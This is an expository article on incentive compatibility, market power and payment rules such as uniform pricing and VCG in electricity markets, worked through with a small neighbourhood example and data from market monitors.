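# Incentive compatibility and social welfare in energy markets with many self-interested agents

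## What the market operator needs to know and what truthful reporting requires

An electricity market matches producers with consumers for each hour and sets what each pays or receives. Economists call its rules a mechanism. A mechanism is incentive compatible when no participant gains by misreporting its costs, needs or forecasts. Social welfare is the total value of consumption minus the total cost of production, and the market operator can find the schedule with the highest welfare only if participants' reports are true. The study of such rules, called mechanism design, began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, Hurwicz described a mechanism in 1960 as a system for exchanging messages, and in 1972 added the question of whether the senders have any reason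 to be honest.

Electricity systems used to have a modest number of participants with fixed roles. Now a single house may consume, generate and store power, and software may trade on its behalf. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks*, Keren, Essayeh and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of agent. A grid manager runs the network and its markets and tries to keep the network stable at the lowest operating cost. Grid agents represent the participants, and each pursues its own reward subject to its owner's preferences, such as comfort or limiting battery wear. As market operator, the grid manager collects reports, decides who produces and consumes, and sets payments. The grid-edge agents are the households, devices and small generators at the consumer end of the network, or the software that acts for them. Keren and colleagues, whose survey mainly concerns agents that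 learn by trial and error, require the rules between the two sides to induce truthful reports and achieve stability and social welfare. These terms need definitions, especially "stability", which has more than one meaning.

### From the day-ahead schedule to the bill

On the day before delivery, buyers and sellers send the operator their bids and offers for each hour. The operator accepts some, rejects the rest and computes a price. On the day of delivery, consumption differs from the schedule because nobody can predict exactly how much homes and factories will use. The operator then calls on plants or batteries that can change their output quickly. Afterwards, in settlement, it charges or credits participants for their imbalances, the differences between what they scheduled and what they did. If buyers schedule 100 MWh for an hour and then draw 106, somebody has to supply the extra 6 MWh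 at short notice, and settlement determines who pays for it.

*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (Koumpis, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence and the institutions behind it. In Europe, a nominated electricity market operator runs the day-ahead market and a transmission system operator balances the grid. In the organised markets of the United States, an independent system operator typically does both. A retail supplier buys for individual households, or an aggregator bundles many small agents and trades for them, so households do not bid in the wholesale market themselves.

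The two stages matter for incentives because an agent cares about its total payment. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025), drivers bid for charging sessions a day ahead and again in real time. The real-time allocation overrides the earlier one, but each driver pays the sum of both charges. A report that looks harmless in one stage can therefore earn money in the other. The operator cannot check reports directly because it cannot measure how much a consumer expects to need. Koumpis and colleagues argue from public data for three European countries that some participants exploit this.

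### What the agents know and the operator does not

A producer privately knows its cost per unit and its capacity, and a buyer privately knows how much it values a unit and how many units it wants. Koumpis and colleagues build their day-ahead model from these four numbers. At the grid edge, there is more private information, and it is more personal. Keren and colleagues give the usual objective of a home appliance as a weighted sum of the user's satisfaction and the cost of consumption. Only the household knows the weights and the lowest bedroom temperature it will accept.

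Cars make the division between public and private facts unusually clear. El Amrani, Horel and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles*, model a station that already knows each car's battery capacity, initial charge and maximum charging rate. It does not know when the driver wants to leave, how much charge the driver wants by then, or how much the driver minds a delay or a shortfall. The driver's cost is

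α(τ − τᵈ)² + β(shortfall in charge)² + battery wear,

where τ is the departure time that the station assigns, τᵈ is the time the driver wants, and α and β measure inflexibility. Because of the square, a second hour of delay costs three times as much as the first.

El Amrani and colleagues simulated five cars at a congested station, over twenty runs, and compared schedules that used each driver's own α with schedules that used only the average. On survey data, using individual values cut total cost by 0.15 per cent, since most drivers in the survey had given nearly the same answer. When the researchers constructed a more varied population, half of it with no objection to delay, the saving rose to 33.95 per cent. That population is artificial, so the larger figure is not a forecast for any real car park. Still, the contrast suggests that a designer should find out how much agents differ before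 building an elaborate mechanism to elicit the differences.

An agent's interest diverges from total welfare because other agents bear part of the harm its report causes. In the same simulations, with no payments to the station, a driver who claimed to be less flexible than they were benefited, because the station became less likely to delay that driver and more likely to delay another. *CONSENT* (2026), a negotiation framework for charging cars at buildings, considers two similar lies, in which a driver reports an earlier departure than planned or a higher charge than needed. Both leave the scheduler fewer feasible schedules.

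*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a less direct lie. Two car owners share a charging algorithm, and one of them understates their household's other consumption before midnight and overstates it afterwards. The algorithm then moves the other car's charging towards the earlier hours, which lowers the liar's bill but raises the total cost of charging.

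Not every agent is large or sophisticated enough to do this. In *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ma and Kumar (2019) distinguish price takers, who honestly disclose what they would produce or consume at an announced price, from price anticipators, who account for their own effect on the price. If every agent were a price taker, the operator would only need to announce prices.

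### Allocation, payment and a neighbourhood with three suppliers

Write rᵢ for the report of agent i, and r for all the reports together. A mechanism is a pair of functions: an allocation rule x(r), which fixes how much each agent produces or consumes, and a payment rule t(r), which fixes the money tᵢ that each agent receives (negative if the agent pays). The agent's utility is

uᵢ = vᵢ(x) + tᵢ,

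where vᵢ(x) is the worth of the allocation to the agent before any money changes hands. A consumer who values electricity at 25 cents per kWh and gets 3 kWh has a vᵢ of 75 cents. For a producer, vᵢ is minus the cost of production. Adding value and money like this assumes that agents are indifferent to risk. The assumption is not innocent: Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, point out that incentive compatibility typically breaks down without it.

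Social welfare is the sum of the values,

W(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ(x),

and an efficient allocation rule picks the feasible x with the largest W. Payments drop out of the sum, since what one party pays another receives.

Suppose a neighbourhood needs 10 kWh in one hour. Three agents can each supply up to 4 kWh, and the operator can import the rest from the wider grid.

| Source | Cost (cents per kWh) | Capacity (kWh) | Cheapest dispatch (kWh) | Cost (cents) |
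|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| B | 14 | 4 | 4 | 56 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Grid import | 30 | as needed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | 136 |

The need is fixed, so the dispatch with the lowest cost also has the highest welfare. Importing everything would cost 300 cents.

Now suppose the operator pays each agent its own reported cost for every kWh it supplies. (Most electricity markets instead pay everyone the same price per unit.) Honest agents then make no profit. If A and C are honest, B can report a little under 20 cents, still supply 4 kWh and make a profit of almost 24 cents. This lie raises B's payment without changing the dispatch. B's most profitable lie, however, is to report a little under 30 cents. The operator then takes 4 kWh from A, 4 from C and only 2 from B, and B makes almost 32 cents on those 2 kWh. This wastes 12 cents of resources, because the true cost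 of the hour rises from 136 cents to 148, and the households' bill rises from 136 cents to about 180.

Balcan and colleagues mention that British generators have sold their output in auctions with this payment rule. They also list reasons why rules that reward misreporting survive in practice. The first is that such rules are often easier to explain.

### Degrees of truthfulness

Let θᵢ stand for the truth about agent i, and let Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) be the utility it ends up with when it reports rᵢ and the others report r₋ᵢ. A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if

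Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every truth θᵢ and all reports rᵢ and r₋ᵢ.

An agent under such a mechanism needs no opinion about its neighbours. Household software could simply pass on its owner's data.

Bayesian truthfulness is weaker. Honesty has to be best only on average, given the agent's beliefs and honest reports by the others:

E[Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)] for every i, θᵢ and rᵢ.

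Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, tests a simple bargain against this condition. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and each side thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 and reports this truthfully sells at $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If the same seller claims $80, the object sells only half the time, but at $90, for an average of $45. The plan therefore fails the condition even though it looks fair, and the lie also prevents the sale to a buyer who values the object at $20.

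Approximate truthfulness allows a gain up to a stated amount ε:

Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − ε.

Balcan and colleagues use the version with averages on both sides, as in the Bayesian condition. The choice of version can change ε a good deal, so a limit on what agents can gain means little without knowing what it assumes about the other agents. In the neighbourhood, when the operator pays reported costs and the other two agents are honest, A can gain almost 40 cents by misreporting its cost, B almost 32 and C almost 20, so ε has to be 40 cents. If the others may report anything, ε has to be 80 cents, because A can sell all of its 4 kWh at just under the import price when B and C both ask for more than 30 cents.

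"Incentive compatible" on its own can mean any of these. Ma and Kumar use it only for dominant strategies, while Koumpis and colleagues aim for an approximate Bayesian version.

Two further requirements concern money. Voluntary participation means that no honest agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out,

Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ oᵢ for every i, θᵢ and r₋ᵢ,

where oᵢ is the agent's utility from staying out. Much depends on oᵢ. Ma and Kumar set it to zero, for an agent that neither produces nor consumes. Prosumers, who do both, usually have something better to fall back on, and *Automated Market Making for Energy Sharing* (2025) takes direct trade with the grid as their alternative. El Amrani and colleagues compare each driver's result with leaving the car uncharged, which is a low bar for anyone with another charger nearby; they note that the constraint can be adapted.

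Budget balance means that the operator pays out no more than it takes in,

Σᵢ tᵢ(r) ≤ 0,

with consumers' payments counted as negative and grid import treated as one more supplier. Under honest reports the pay-as-reported rule would satisfy both conditions in the neighbourhood: no supplier makes a loss, and the households pay exactly the 136 cents that the suppliers receive. Truthfulness is what it lacks, and repairs to one property tend to disturb another. The local market in *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) announces prices and gives prosumers the trades they ask for at those prices, so that none of them loses, but this can leave the operator short of money. A fee on trades covers the gap, and the fee can push some prosumers below zero. Both the fee per unit and the gain from misreporting shrink as the market grows, so the design is approximately truthful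 and approximately voluntary in large markets. Ma and Kumar cite a proof that no mechanism can, in general, be efficient, dominant-strategy truthful, voluntary and budget balanced at once.

### The revelation principle

A designer could run an auction in several rounds, let agents haggle, or post prices and watch the response. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through all of these separately. It states that whatever outcome agents reach in an equilibrium of any mechanism, a direct mechanism can reproduce it, where "direct" means that agents simply report their private information, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.)

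To prove this, suppose that the suppliers in the pay-as-reported market are in an equilibrium in which each adds some mark-up to its cost. The operator could instead ask for true costs, add the same mark-ups itself, and dispatch and pay as before. If a supplier could gain by lying to this operator, it could also have gained by changing its mark-up in the original market, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So if no truthful direct mechanism achieves a given outcome, no other mechanism does.

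The principle does not guarantee an efficient market. The same construction leaves dispatch and payments unchanged, so the new market is truthful but exactly as wasteful as the old one. Honest reporting also need not be the only equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have worse ones, and participants might end up in one of those.

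Myerson's version also assumes a trustworthy mediator to whom everyone reports separately and in confidence. Myerson repairs the bargain above by letting the sale go through with probability 5/6 when only one side has admitted to being eager. The price is then $80 if the buyer is the eager side and $20 if the seller is. A $0 seller now earns $33.33 on average whether it lies or not, so honesty is an equilibrium, but a worthwhile sale is lost one time in twelve. If the seller learns that the buyer has reported $100, however, it earns $50 by being honest and about $67 on average by claiming $80. An operator that leaks bids before the deadline can therefore give participants a reason to lie, even if the mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium when reports stay confidential.

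Agents in Myerson's problem must both report truthfully and do what the plan assigns them. A driver may honestly announce a six o'clock departure and still unplug at five. El Amrani and colleagues assume that cars follow their schedules and suggest fines or temporary bans to enforce this.

The revelation principle can fail when some lies are impossible or costly. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives the case of an agent who can pretend to arrive later than she did, but not earlier. A driver at a charging station is in this position, since she can delay plugging in but cannot plug in before she arrives. Kephart also gives the example of a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. Making decent produce look fresh costs 10, making rotten produce look decent costs 10, and making rotten produce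 look fresh costs 30. The buyer wants every crate except the rotten ones. If she accepts whatever looks decent, the seller of a rotten crate will spend 10 to gain 20. If she accepts only what looks fresh, the seller of a decent crate will pay to make it look fresh, the seller of a rotten one will not, and the buyer will get only the crates she wants. No truthful mechanism achieves this. Where meters or physical checks make some false reports costly, a designer who considers only truthful mechanisms may therefore miss a better one.

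Reporting everything at once can be a burden. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004) shows that mechanisms with several steps can cut communication and computation from exponential to linear.

### Three meanings of stability

Economists usually call an outcome stable if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent wants to deviate alone. Dominant-strategy truthfulness provides a strong form of stability, because honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others do. Under Bayesian truthfulness, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if agents hold the right beliefs and expect the others to report honestly.

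Stability can also mean that no group wants to leave. The set of outcomes with this property is the core. If W(S) is the most welfare that a group S could produce by dealing among themselves, an outcome is in the core when it is feasible and

Σᵢ∈S uᵢ ≥ W(S) for every group S, including groups that contain the operator.

In the neighbourhood, the operator could replace C's supply by importing 2 kWh, which would raise the total cost from 136 to 156 cents. If C's payment exceeds its own costs by more than 20 cents, the operator, A and B can gain by dropping C and sharing the difference. The arrangement is then unstable, even if C is content and every report is honest. Ma and Kumar mention a family of mechanisms that select outcomes from the core and balance the budget, but these are only approximately truthful.

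Engineers mean something else, that the physical grid stays within its limits. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and frequency, voltage and the flow on each line have to stay in their permitted ranges. Keren and colleagues point out that markets trade real power, which runs heaters and lights, but voltage also depends on reactive power, which does no useful work. A market can therefore clear at a price that suits everybody and still leave the voltage on some street out of range.

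Grid limits restrict which allocations x the operator may choose, and they change which sellers are needed. If the cable from A could carry only 3 kWh in the hour, the cheapest dispatch would be 3 kWh from A, 4 from B and 3 from C, at 146 cents. A's cheap fourth kWh could not be delivered, and C would sell 50% more. Some market models build such limits into the allocation rule, and others compute the trades and check for violations afterwards. Checking afterwards is simpler but can set off a loop that Keren and colleagues describe: new prices change consumption, which may destabilize the grid, and the operator has to adjust again.

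## Checking whether a uniform price gives agents a reason to misreport

Most electricity markets use a uniform price, so everyone who sells at the same place and time receives the same amount per unit. The operator accepts offers from lowest to highest until they meet demand, then sets the price at the last accepted offer. In the neighbourhood that needs 10 kWh, suppliers A, B and C honestly offer at their true costs of 10, 14 and 20 cents per kWh. The operator takes 4 kWh from A, 4 from B and 2 from C, so the price is 20 cents. A makes a profit of 40 cents, B makes 24 and C makes nothing. The households pay 200 cents in total, compared with 136 if each supplier received only its true cost.

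The uniform price raises the bill but removes one reason to misreport. Under the pay-as-reported rule, B profited by claiming a cost just under 20 cents. Now that claim changes nothing, because C's offer sets the price and B already receives 20 cents.

### The price-taking result

The operator wants the outputs xᵢ that minimise total cost Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ = 10 and to each supplier's capacity kᵢ. Let λ be the amount by which total cost would rise if the neighbourhood needed one more kWh. At the cheapest dispatch,

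xᵢ = kᵢ if cᵢ < λ,

xᵢ = 0 if cᵢ > λ,

0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ kᵢ if cᵢ = λ.

Here λ is 20, since C would supply an eleventh kWh. If a supplier receives λ per kWh and believes it cannot change λ, it chooses xᵢ to maximise its profit (λ − cᵢ)xᵢ, and the solution is the same three lines. Each supplier's selfish choice is therefore consistent with the cheapest dispatch.

Shomalzadeh and Monshizadeh (2024), in *Towards a Socially Acceptable Competitive Equilibrium in Energy Markets*, state the result for prosumers on an isolated microgrid. Prosumer i generates aᵢ at no cost, consumes xᵢ, and trades the difference at the price λ. It maximises fᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(xᵢ − aᵢ), where fᵢ is the value of its consumption, so it consumes until fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ. An operator who maximises Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), subject to total consumption equalling total generation, gets the same equation, with λ as the multiplier on that constraint. The solution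 is unique if each extra kWh is worth strictly less than the one before. The neighbourhood doesn't meet this condition, because its costs are constant per kWh. At 20 cents C makes zero profit whatever it produces, so the operator has to instruct it to produce 2 kWh.

The result only concerns efficiency. Shomalzadeh and Monshizadeh stress that the equilibrium price may be very high and may favour the wealthy, and most of their paper is about adjusting the agents' utility functions to keep the price under an agreed limit.

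### A price for each point of the network

When lines fill up, one more kWh costs more to supply in some places than in others. A locational marginal price is a uniform price computed separately for each point, or node, of the network. Pu and Garcia (2016), in *Iterative Mechanisms for Electricity Markets*, write the day-ahead problem as

maximise Σᵢ [vᵢ(dᵢ) − Cᵢ(xᵢ)]

subject to Σᵢ (xᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0 and −zₗ ≤ Σᵢ ηₗᵢ(xᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ zₗ for every line l,

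together with the generators' own limits. Here dᵢ is consumption at node i, xᵢ is production there, zₗ is the capacity of line l, and ηₗᵢ is the share of a kWh injected at node i that flows over line l. The optimality conditions give each node the price

pᵢ = λ − Σₗ ηₗᵢμₗ,

where μₗ is the welfare that one more unit of capacity on line l would add. It is zero for a line with room to spare, and it counts as negative for a line that is full in the reverse direction. Consumers at node i buy until their marginal value equals pᵢ, and generators there produce until their marginal cost does, so the price-taking result carries over.

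In the earlier case where the cable from A carries only 3 kWh, C has to supply 3 kWh instead of 2. One more kWh of cable capacity would let A replace 1 kWh from C and save 10 cents, so μ is 10 and the price at A's end is 20 − 10 = 10 cents. The households pay 200 cents, the suppliers receive 30, 80 and 60, and the operator keeps the remaining 30.

A's own offer now sets A's price. If A claims a cost just under 20 cents, the operator still takes 3 kWh from it, and A collects nearly all of the 30 cents that the operator would have kept. Pu and Garcia observe that nothing in the optimisation guarantees true reports. The operator computes prices from whatever cost and value functions the participants submit.

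### Withholding

A supplier that knows it can move the price has a reason to offer some of its output at more than cost, or to withhold it. Suppose B offers at 29 cents while A and C stay honest. B drops behind C in the ranking and sells only 2 kWh, but it raises the price to 29 cents. The table compares this with the same offer from C.

| Cents | All honest | B offers at 29 | C offers at 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
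| Price per kWh | 20 | 29 | 29 |
| A's profit | 40 | 76 | 76 |
| B's profit | 24 | 30 | 60 |
| C's profit | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| Production cost | 136 | 148 | 136 |
| Households' bill | 200 | 290 | 290 |

B's misreport earns it 6 cents and costs the households 90. Most of the difference goes to A and C, who did not misreport, and 12 cents are wasted because C's more expensive power replaces 2 kWh of B's. C's misreport costs the households just as much but wastes nothing, since C was already the last supplier in the ranking and its output stays at 2 kWh. This result depends on the households' need being fixed. If they cut their consumption when the price rose, some of the lost consumption would have been worth more than the 20 cents it cost to supply, and C's misreport would reduce welfare too.

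Whether a supplier profits from misreporting its price depends on how much it sells and on the price of the next source in the ranking. B gives up half its sales by misreporting, so it comes out ahead only if the price rises above 26 cents. If imported power cost 25 cents, B would do best to report its price honestly. A cannot profit from misreporting its price even with imports at 30 cents, because selling 2 kWh at just under 30 cents earns it slightly less than the 40 cents it makes honestly. B could also report its price honestly but understate its capacity. Reporting slightly less than 2 kWh would force the operator to import a little, which would raise the price to 30 cents and B's profit to almost 32 cents.

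### Why the gain shrinks in a large market

Two such neighbourhoods together need 20 kWh and have two suppliers of each type. If one B raises its offer to 29 cents, the other five suppliers can still deliver exactly 20 kWh, so the price stays at 20 cents and that B sells nothing. The same happens to a C that raises its offer, so no supplier acting alone in this combined market gains by misreporting its cost.

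Real demand and real offers are uncertain, and a general result has to allow for that. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, do so by asking what an agent can expect when it does not know exactly what the others will report. Suppose the others draw their reports independently from some distribution m that gives every possible report a positive chance. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such m and every ε > 0, there is a market size beyond which

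E[Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)] − ε

for every truth θᵢ and every report rᵢ. This is weaker than approximate truthfulness against all possible reports, because it takes an average over what the others might do. It is stronger than the approximate Bayesian condition, because it has to hold for every distribution of this kind and not only for the one that agents happen to believe in.

In a uniform-price auction of identical goods, such as government bonds, to many buyers, an agent's gain from misreporting has two parts: the effect of changing its allocation at fixed prices, and the effect of changing the prices themselves. The first part is never positive, since an agent that cannot affect the price does best by buying exactly what it wants at that price. The second part shrinks as the market grows, for the same reason that one coin toss in a long series rarely decides whether most are heads.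 An agent's influence falls at a rate of essentially 1/√n, where n is the number of agents, so reducing it tenfold takes a market about a hundred times larger.

A pay-as-bid auction gives buyers a reason to misreport no matter how many agents take part. Even a buyer with no influence on the clearing price gains by bidding just above that price instead of bidding its true value. Adding agents therefore weakens the incentive to misreport only where an agent gains by changing the price.

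Azevedo and Budish also show how much the averaging matters. Suppose there are two objects for each bidder, and every other bidder asks for two at $100. A bidder who knows this can ask for one object instead of two, which leaves one unsold and lowers the price from $100 to zero, however many bidders there are. To do this she must know that supply and demand will match exactly. If each of the others instead asks for four objects, at $100 or $25 with equal probability, she can no longer meaningfully affect the price.

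Electricity markets only partly meet these assumptions. The largest power station remains large even if a thousand households join the market, and a heat wave raises everybody's demand at once, so reports are not independent. Congestion is a more direct problem. If the cable between the two neighbourhoods is out of service, each B faces only one A, one C and the import, and its old misreport becomes profitable again. A full cable has much the same effect, because no more power can come in at any price. Rayati and Teneketzis (2022), in *Electricity Market Design and Implementation*, point out that congestion can in this way turn even a small producer into a local monopolist.

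The relevant n is therefore the number of independent owners who can supply a particular place at a particular hour, which can be small even in a large market. PJM runs the wholesale market for more than 67 million people in all or parts of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, examined the ten facilities that were congested for the most hours in 2025 and found that at six of them, the average number of suppliers able to relieve the congestion was three or fewer (*2025 State of the Market Report for PJM*, 2026).

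### Prosumers as competitors

Grid-edge agents can make a local market less thin. *Quantification of Market Power Mitigation via Efficient Aggregation of Distributed Energy Resources* (Gao, Alshehri and Birge, 2022) compares a market in which prosumers may only buy with one in which they may also sell. The generators are identical, and each chooses its output knowing that producing more lowers the price.

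In their numerical example, power costs 5 per unit to generate. Two prosumers value consumption x at 10x − 0.1x², and the first can generate 10 units and the second 30. With a single generator and no sales by prosumers, only the first prosumer trades. The generator sells it 7.5 units at a price of 6.5. The efficient outcome is 15 units at a price of 5, so the welfare loss is 5.625. If the second prosumer is allowed to sell, it supplies 7.5 units at a price of 5.5, the generator supplies 5, and the loss falls to 1.25. The generator still restricts its output, but it now loses more sales when it raises the price, because the first prosumer buys less and the second sells more.

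The loss also falls with the number of generators N, in proportion to 1/(N + 1)² in this example. With four generators, it is 0.9 without prosumer sales and 0.2 with them. The direction of the effect is proven under the model's assumptions of quadratic values, constant generating costs and a single location. The model also assumes that prosumers report honestly and that their aggregator passes their offers through as if they had traded directly, which may not hold. An aggregator that held back its customers' power to raise the price would be another supplier with market power. Because the model has only one location, it also doesn't account for prosumers' power being worth more on the importing side of a full line than on the exporting side.

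### Tests, caps and fines

An operator could remove the incentive to misreport by changing the payment rule, as VCG does, but electricity markets mostly keep the uniform price and restrict offers instead. They usually start by testing for pivotal suppliers. A supplier is pivotal if the others together cannot meet demand. If the neighbourhood lost its import connection, A, B and C would each be pivotal, because any two of them can supply only 8 of the 10 kWh. When demand is fixed, a pivotal supplier can set the price as high as it likes. PJM's version of the test checks whether three suppliers are jointly pivotal in a local market behind a full transmission line.

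Each generator in PJM submits the offer it would like to make and a second offer based on its costs. The operator is supposed to use the cost-based offer if the owner fails the test, its offer exceeds the competitive level, and the excess would affect the price. Pu and Garcia describe the same approach in other markets, where an estimate of marginal cost, called a reference level, replaces the generator's bid.

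In 2025, offer caps applied to only 1.5 per cent of generating units' hours in PJM's real-time market and 2.2 per cent in its day-ahead market, counting units that PJM needed for local constraints or for reliability. Monitoring Analytics judged the year's energy prices competitive overall, because the units that set the price generally offered at or near marginal cost. It judged the structure of local markets not competitive, but credited the test with keeping their results competitive in most cases. CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring 2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) puts California's average prices close to those of a highly competitive market, with most supply offered at or near its marginal operating cost.

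The caps still leave several gaps in PJM. One is that they address only local market power. Three suppliers were jointly pivotal in the day-ahead market as a whole on 348 days of 2025, up from 181 in 2024, and no rule limits their offers for that reason. Suppliers in these groups of three set real-time prices with markups above $100 per MWh on 156 days, up from 88, though some also had local market power.

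A unit that fails the local test is not always capped either. When a unit with local market power set the real-time price, its offer included a positive markup 17.1 per cent of the time, which means PJM had used the higher offer. The monitor blames how PJM chooses between a unit's offers. Since 2024 it has recommended that PJM use the cost-based offer of every unit that fails the test, but PJM has not adopted this.

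A cap also depends on an accurate estimate of costs. Markups above and below the cost-based offers almost cancelled out over 2025, at −$0.16 per MWh. Yet Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a slide presentation from April, attributes $6.35 of the average price of $50.73 to market power. That figure is the sum of the net markup and two items that the rules allow in cost-based offers, $3.40 for maintenance and $3.12 for a ten per cent adder. The monitor does not regard these items as short-run marginal costs, and it notes that many units offer below their permitted costs, which suggests that the permitted costs are too high. In the neighbourhood, capping C at cost plus ten per cent would hold the price at 22 cents instead of 29, but would still add a tenth to the households' whole bill.

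When a plant's market revenue does not cover the costs in its offer, market operators commonly pay the difference on top of the uniform price. This payment depends on the agent's own report even if the agent is too small to move any price, so a larger market does not remove the reason to misreport. In PJM, these payments are called uplift, and they grew from $269.8 million in 2024 to $764.8 million in 2025. In California, they are called bid cost recovery, and Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* reports that the state's market monitor has identified gaming concerns about batteries that receive them.

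Regulators rely on penalties for some of these cases. According to RTO Insider's *CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (DMM)*, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved fines on Sonoran West Solar Holdings, which had collected undue cost recovery by submitting misleading figures for how full its batteries were. RTO Insider reports that the commission also fined the power producer AES $6 million for failing to meet its obligations to keep capacity available at eight Californian units. An inspector can check a battery's charge or a plant's availability afterwards. At the grid edge, many of the relevant costs are private preferences, such as how much a household minds a colder bedroom, which are hard to check, so reference levels and fines are of little use. Caps on sellers' offers also don't stop buyers from under-reporting their demand in one market to gain in another.

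### Measuring the best gain from a lone misreport

A pivotal-supplier test gives a yes or a no, and the answer can mislead. An operator who counts the import as a competitor will find nobody pivotal in the neighbourhood, although B and C both have profitable misreports. It is more informative to calculate what each agent could gain:

1. Choose an agent and fix the others' reports. Treat everything under one owner as one agent.
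2. Clear the market with the agent's true cost and record its profit, including any payments outside the price.
3. Clear it again for each alternative report, and compute the profit from the true cost every time.
4. Subtract the honest profit from the best of these, and record separately how much the misreport raises the total cost of production.
5. Repeat for other agents, hours and reports by the rest of the market.

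Step 3 takes few runs with simple offers like these. An agent's sales change only when its offer passes a rival's, so the best inflated offer lies just under one of the rivals' offers. For B, the candidates are just under 20 and just under 30 cents. If the others are honest, the most an agent can gain by misreporting its cost is zero for A, just under 8 cents for B and just under 20 cents for C. The uniform price is therefore approximately truthful with an ε of 20 cents, half the figure for the pay-as-reported rule. If the others may report anything, ε rises to 40 cents, again half. In the worst case, B and C both offer below 10 cents, so A sets the price and can raise it to almost 30 cents on the 2 kWh it sells. C gains most but wastes nothing, so ranking the agents by gain gives a different order from ranking them by harm.

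When an agent must make its offer before demand is known, the analyst should compare offers by their average earnings across the possible levels of demand. Suppose that the neighbourhood is equally likely to need 7 or 10 kWh, and B must make its offer before finding out which. An honest B earns nothing at 7 kWh, when it sets the price itself, and 24 cents at 10 kWh, for an average of 12 cents. An offer just under 30 cents sells nothing at 7 kWh and earns an average of 16 cents. An offer just under 20 cents sells 3 kWh or 4 kWh and earns an average of 21 cents. This last offer is B's best, and it gains B 9 cents over honesty without changing the dispatch. An analyst who picked the best misreport for each level of demand separately would overstate the average gain as 13 cents.

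In a real market, the analyst has to estimate the agent's true costs, with the weaknesses already described, and can take the other agents' reports from past offers. If those offers contain markups, the result measures the agent's incentive to misreport under present conditions, not when all the others report honestly. Every run also holds the others' reports fixed, so the calculation cannot detect sellers whose software learns to keep prices high without any agreement.

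## Paying each agent for its effect on the others

Under a uniform price, supplier B gains by inflating its offer because the offer can raise the price of everything B sells. A different payment rule can remove this incentive. Suppose an operator buys one indivisible block of power from the seller with the lowest offer and pays it the second-lowest offer. A seller's offer then determines whether it sells, but not the price it receives, so it can't gain by misstating its cost. If it asks for more than its cost, it may lose a profitable sale, and if it asks for less, it may have to sell at a loss.

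The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any number of agents and any grid. It pays each agent the difference its presence makes to everyone else. Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour (2016), in *Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets*, trace the mechanism from Vickrey's 1961 analysis of single-item sales to the general versions by Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973.

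### From the schedule to the payment

Let v̂ⱼ be the value function that agent j reports. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Find the allocation x* that maximises total reported welfare, Σⱼ v̂ⱼ(x).
2. Leave out agent i and solve the problem again. Call the others' welfare in this second solution W₋ᵢ.
3. Pay agent i the difference in the others' welfare,

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − W₋ᵢ.

In the neighbourhood, the need is fixed and a supplier's value is minus its cost. Agent i's payment is therefore what power from the others, including the grid, would cost without agent i, less what it costs with agent i. Without B, the operator would take 4 kWh from A, 4 from C and 2 from the grid, for 180 cents. With B supplying 4 kWh, it takes 4 from A and 2 from C, for 80 cents. B receives the difference of 100 cents, which is the cost of the power it replaces, 2 kWh of imports at 30 cents per kWh and 2 kWh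 from C at 20.

| Cents | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' cost without the agent | 196 | 180 | 156 | |
| Others' cost with the agent | 96 | 80 | 96 | |
| VCG payment | 100 | 100 | 60 | 260 |
| Agent's own cost | 40 | 56 | 40 | 136 |
| Profit | 60 | 44 | 20 | 124 |
| Payment under an honest uniform price | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

The households pay 60 cents more than they would under a uniform price with honest offers. But a uniform price gives B a reason to offer dishonestly, and when it offers at 29 cents, the bill is 290 cents.

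Under VCG the same offer hurts B. The operator takes 4 kWh from C and only 2 from B, so the others' power costs 120 cents and B receives 180 − 120 = 60. B's 2 kWh cost 28 cents to produce, so its profit falls from 44 cents to 32. This 12-cent loss equals the value of the resources that B's misreport wastes. Claiming a capacity of only 2 kWh would have the same result.

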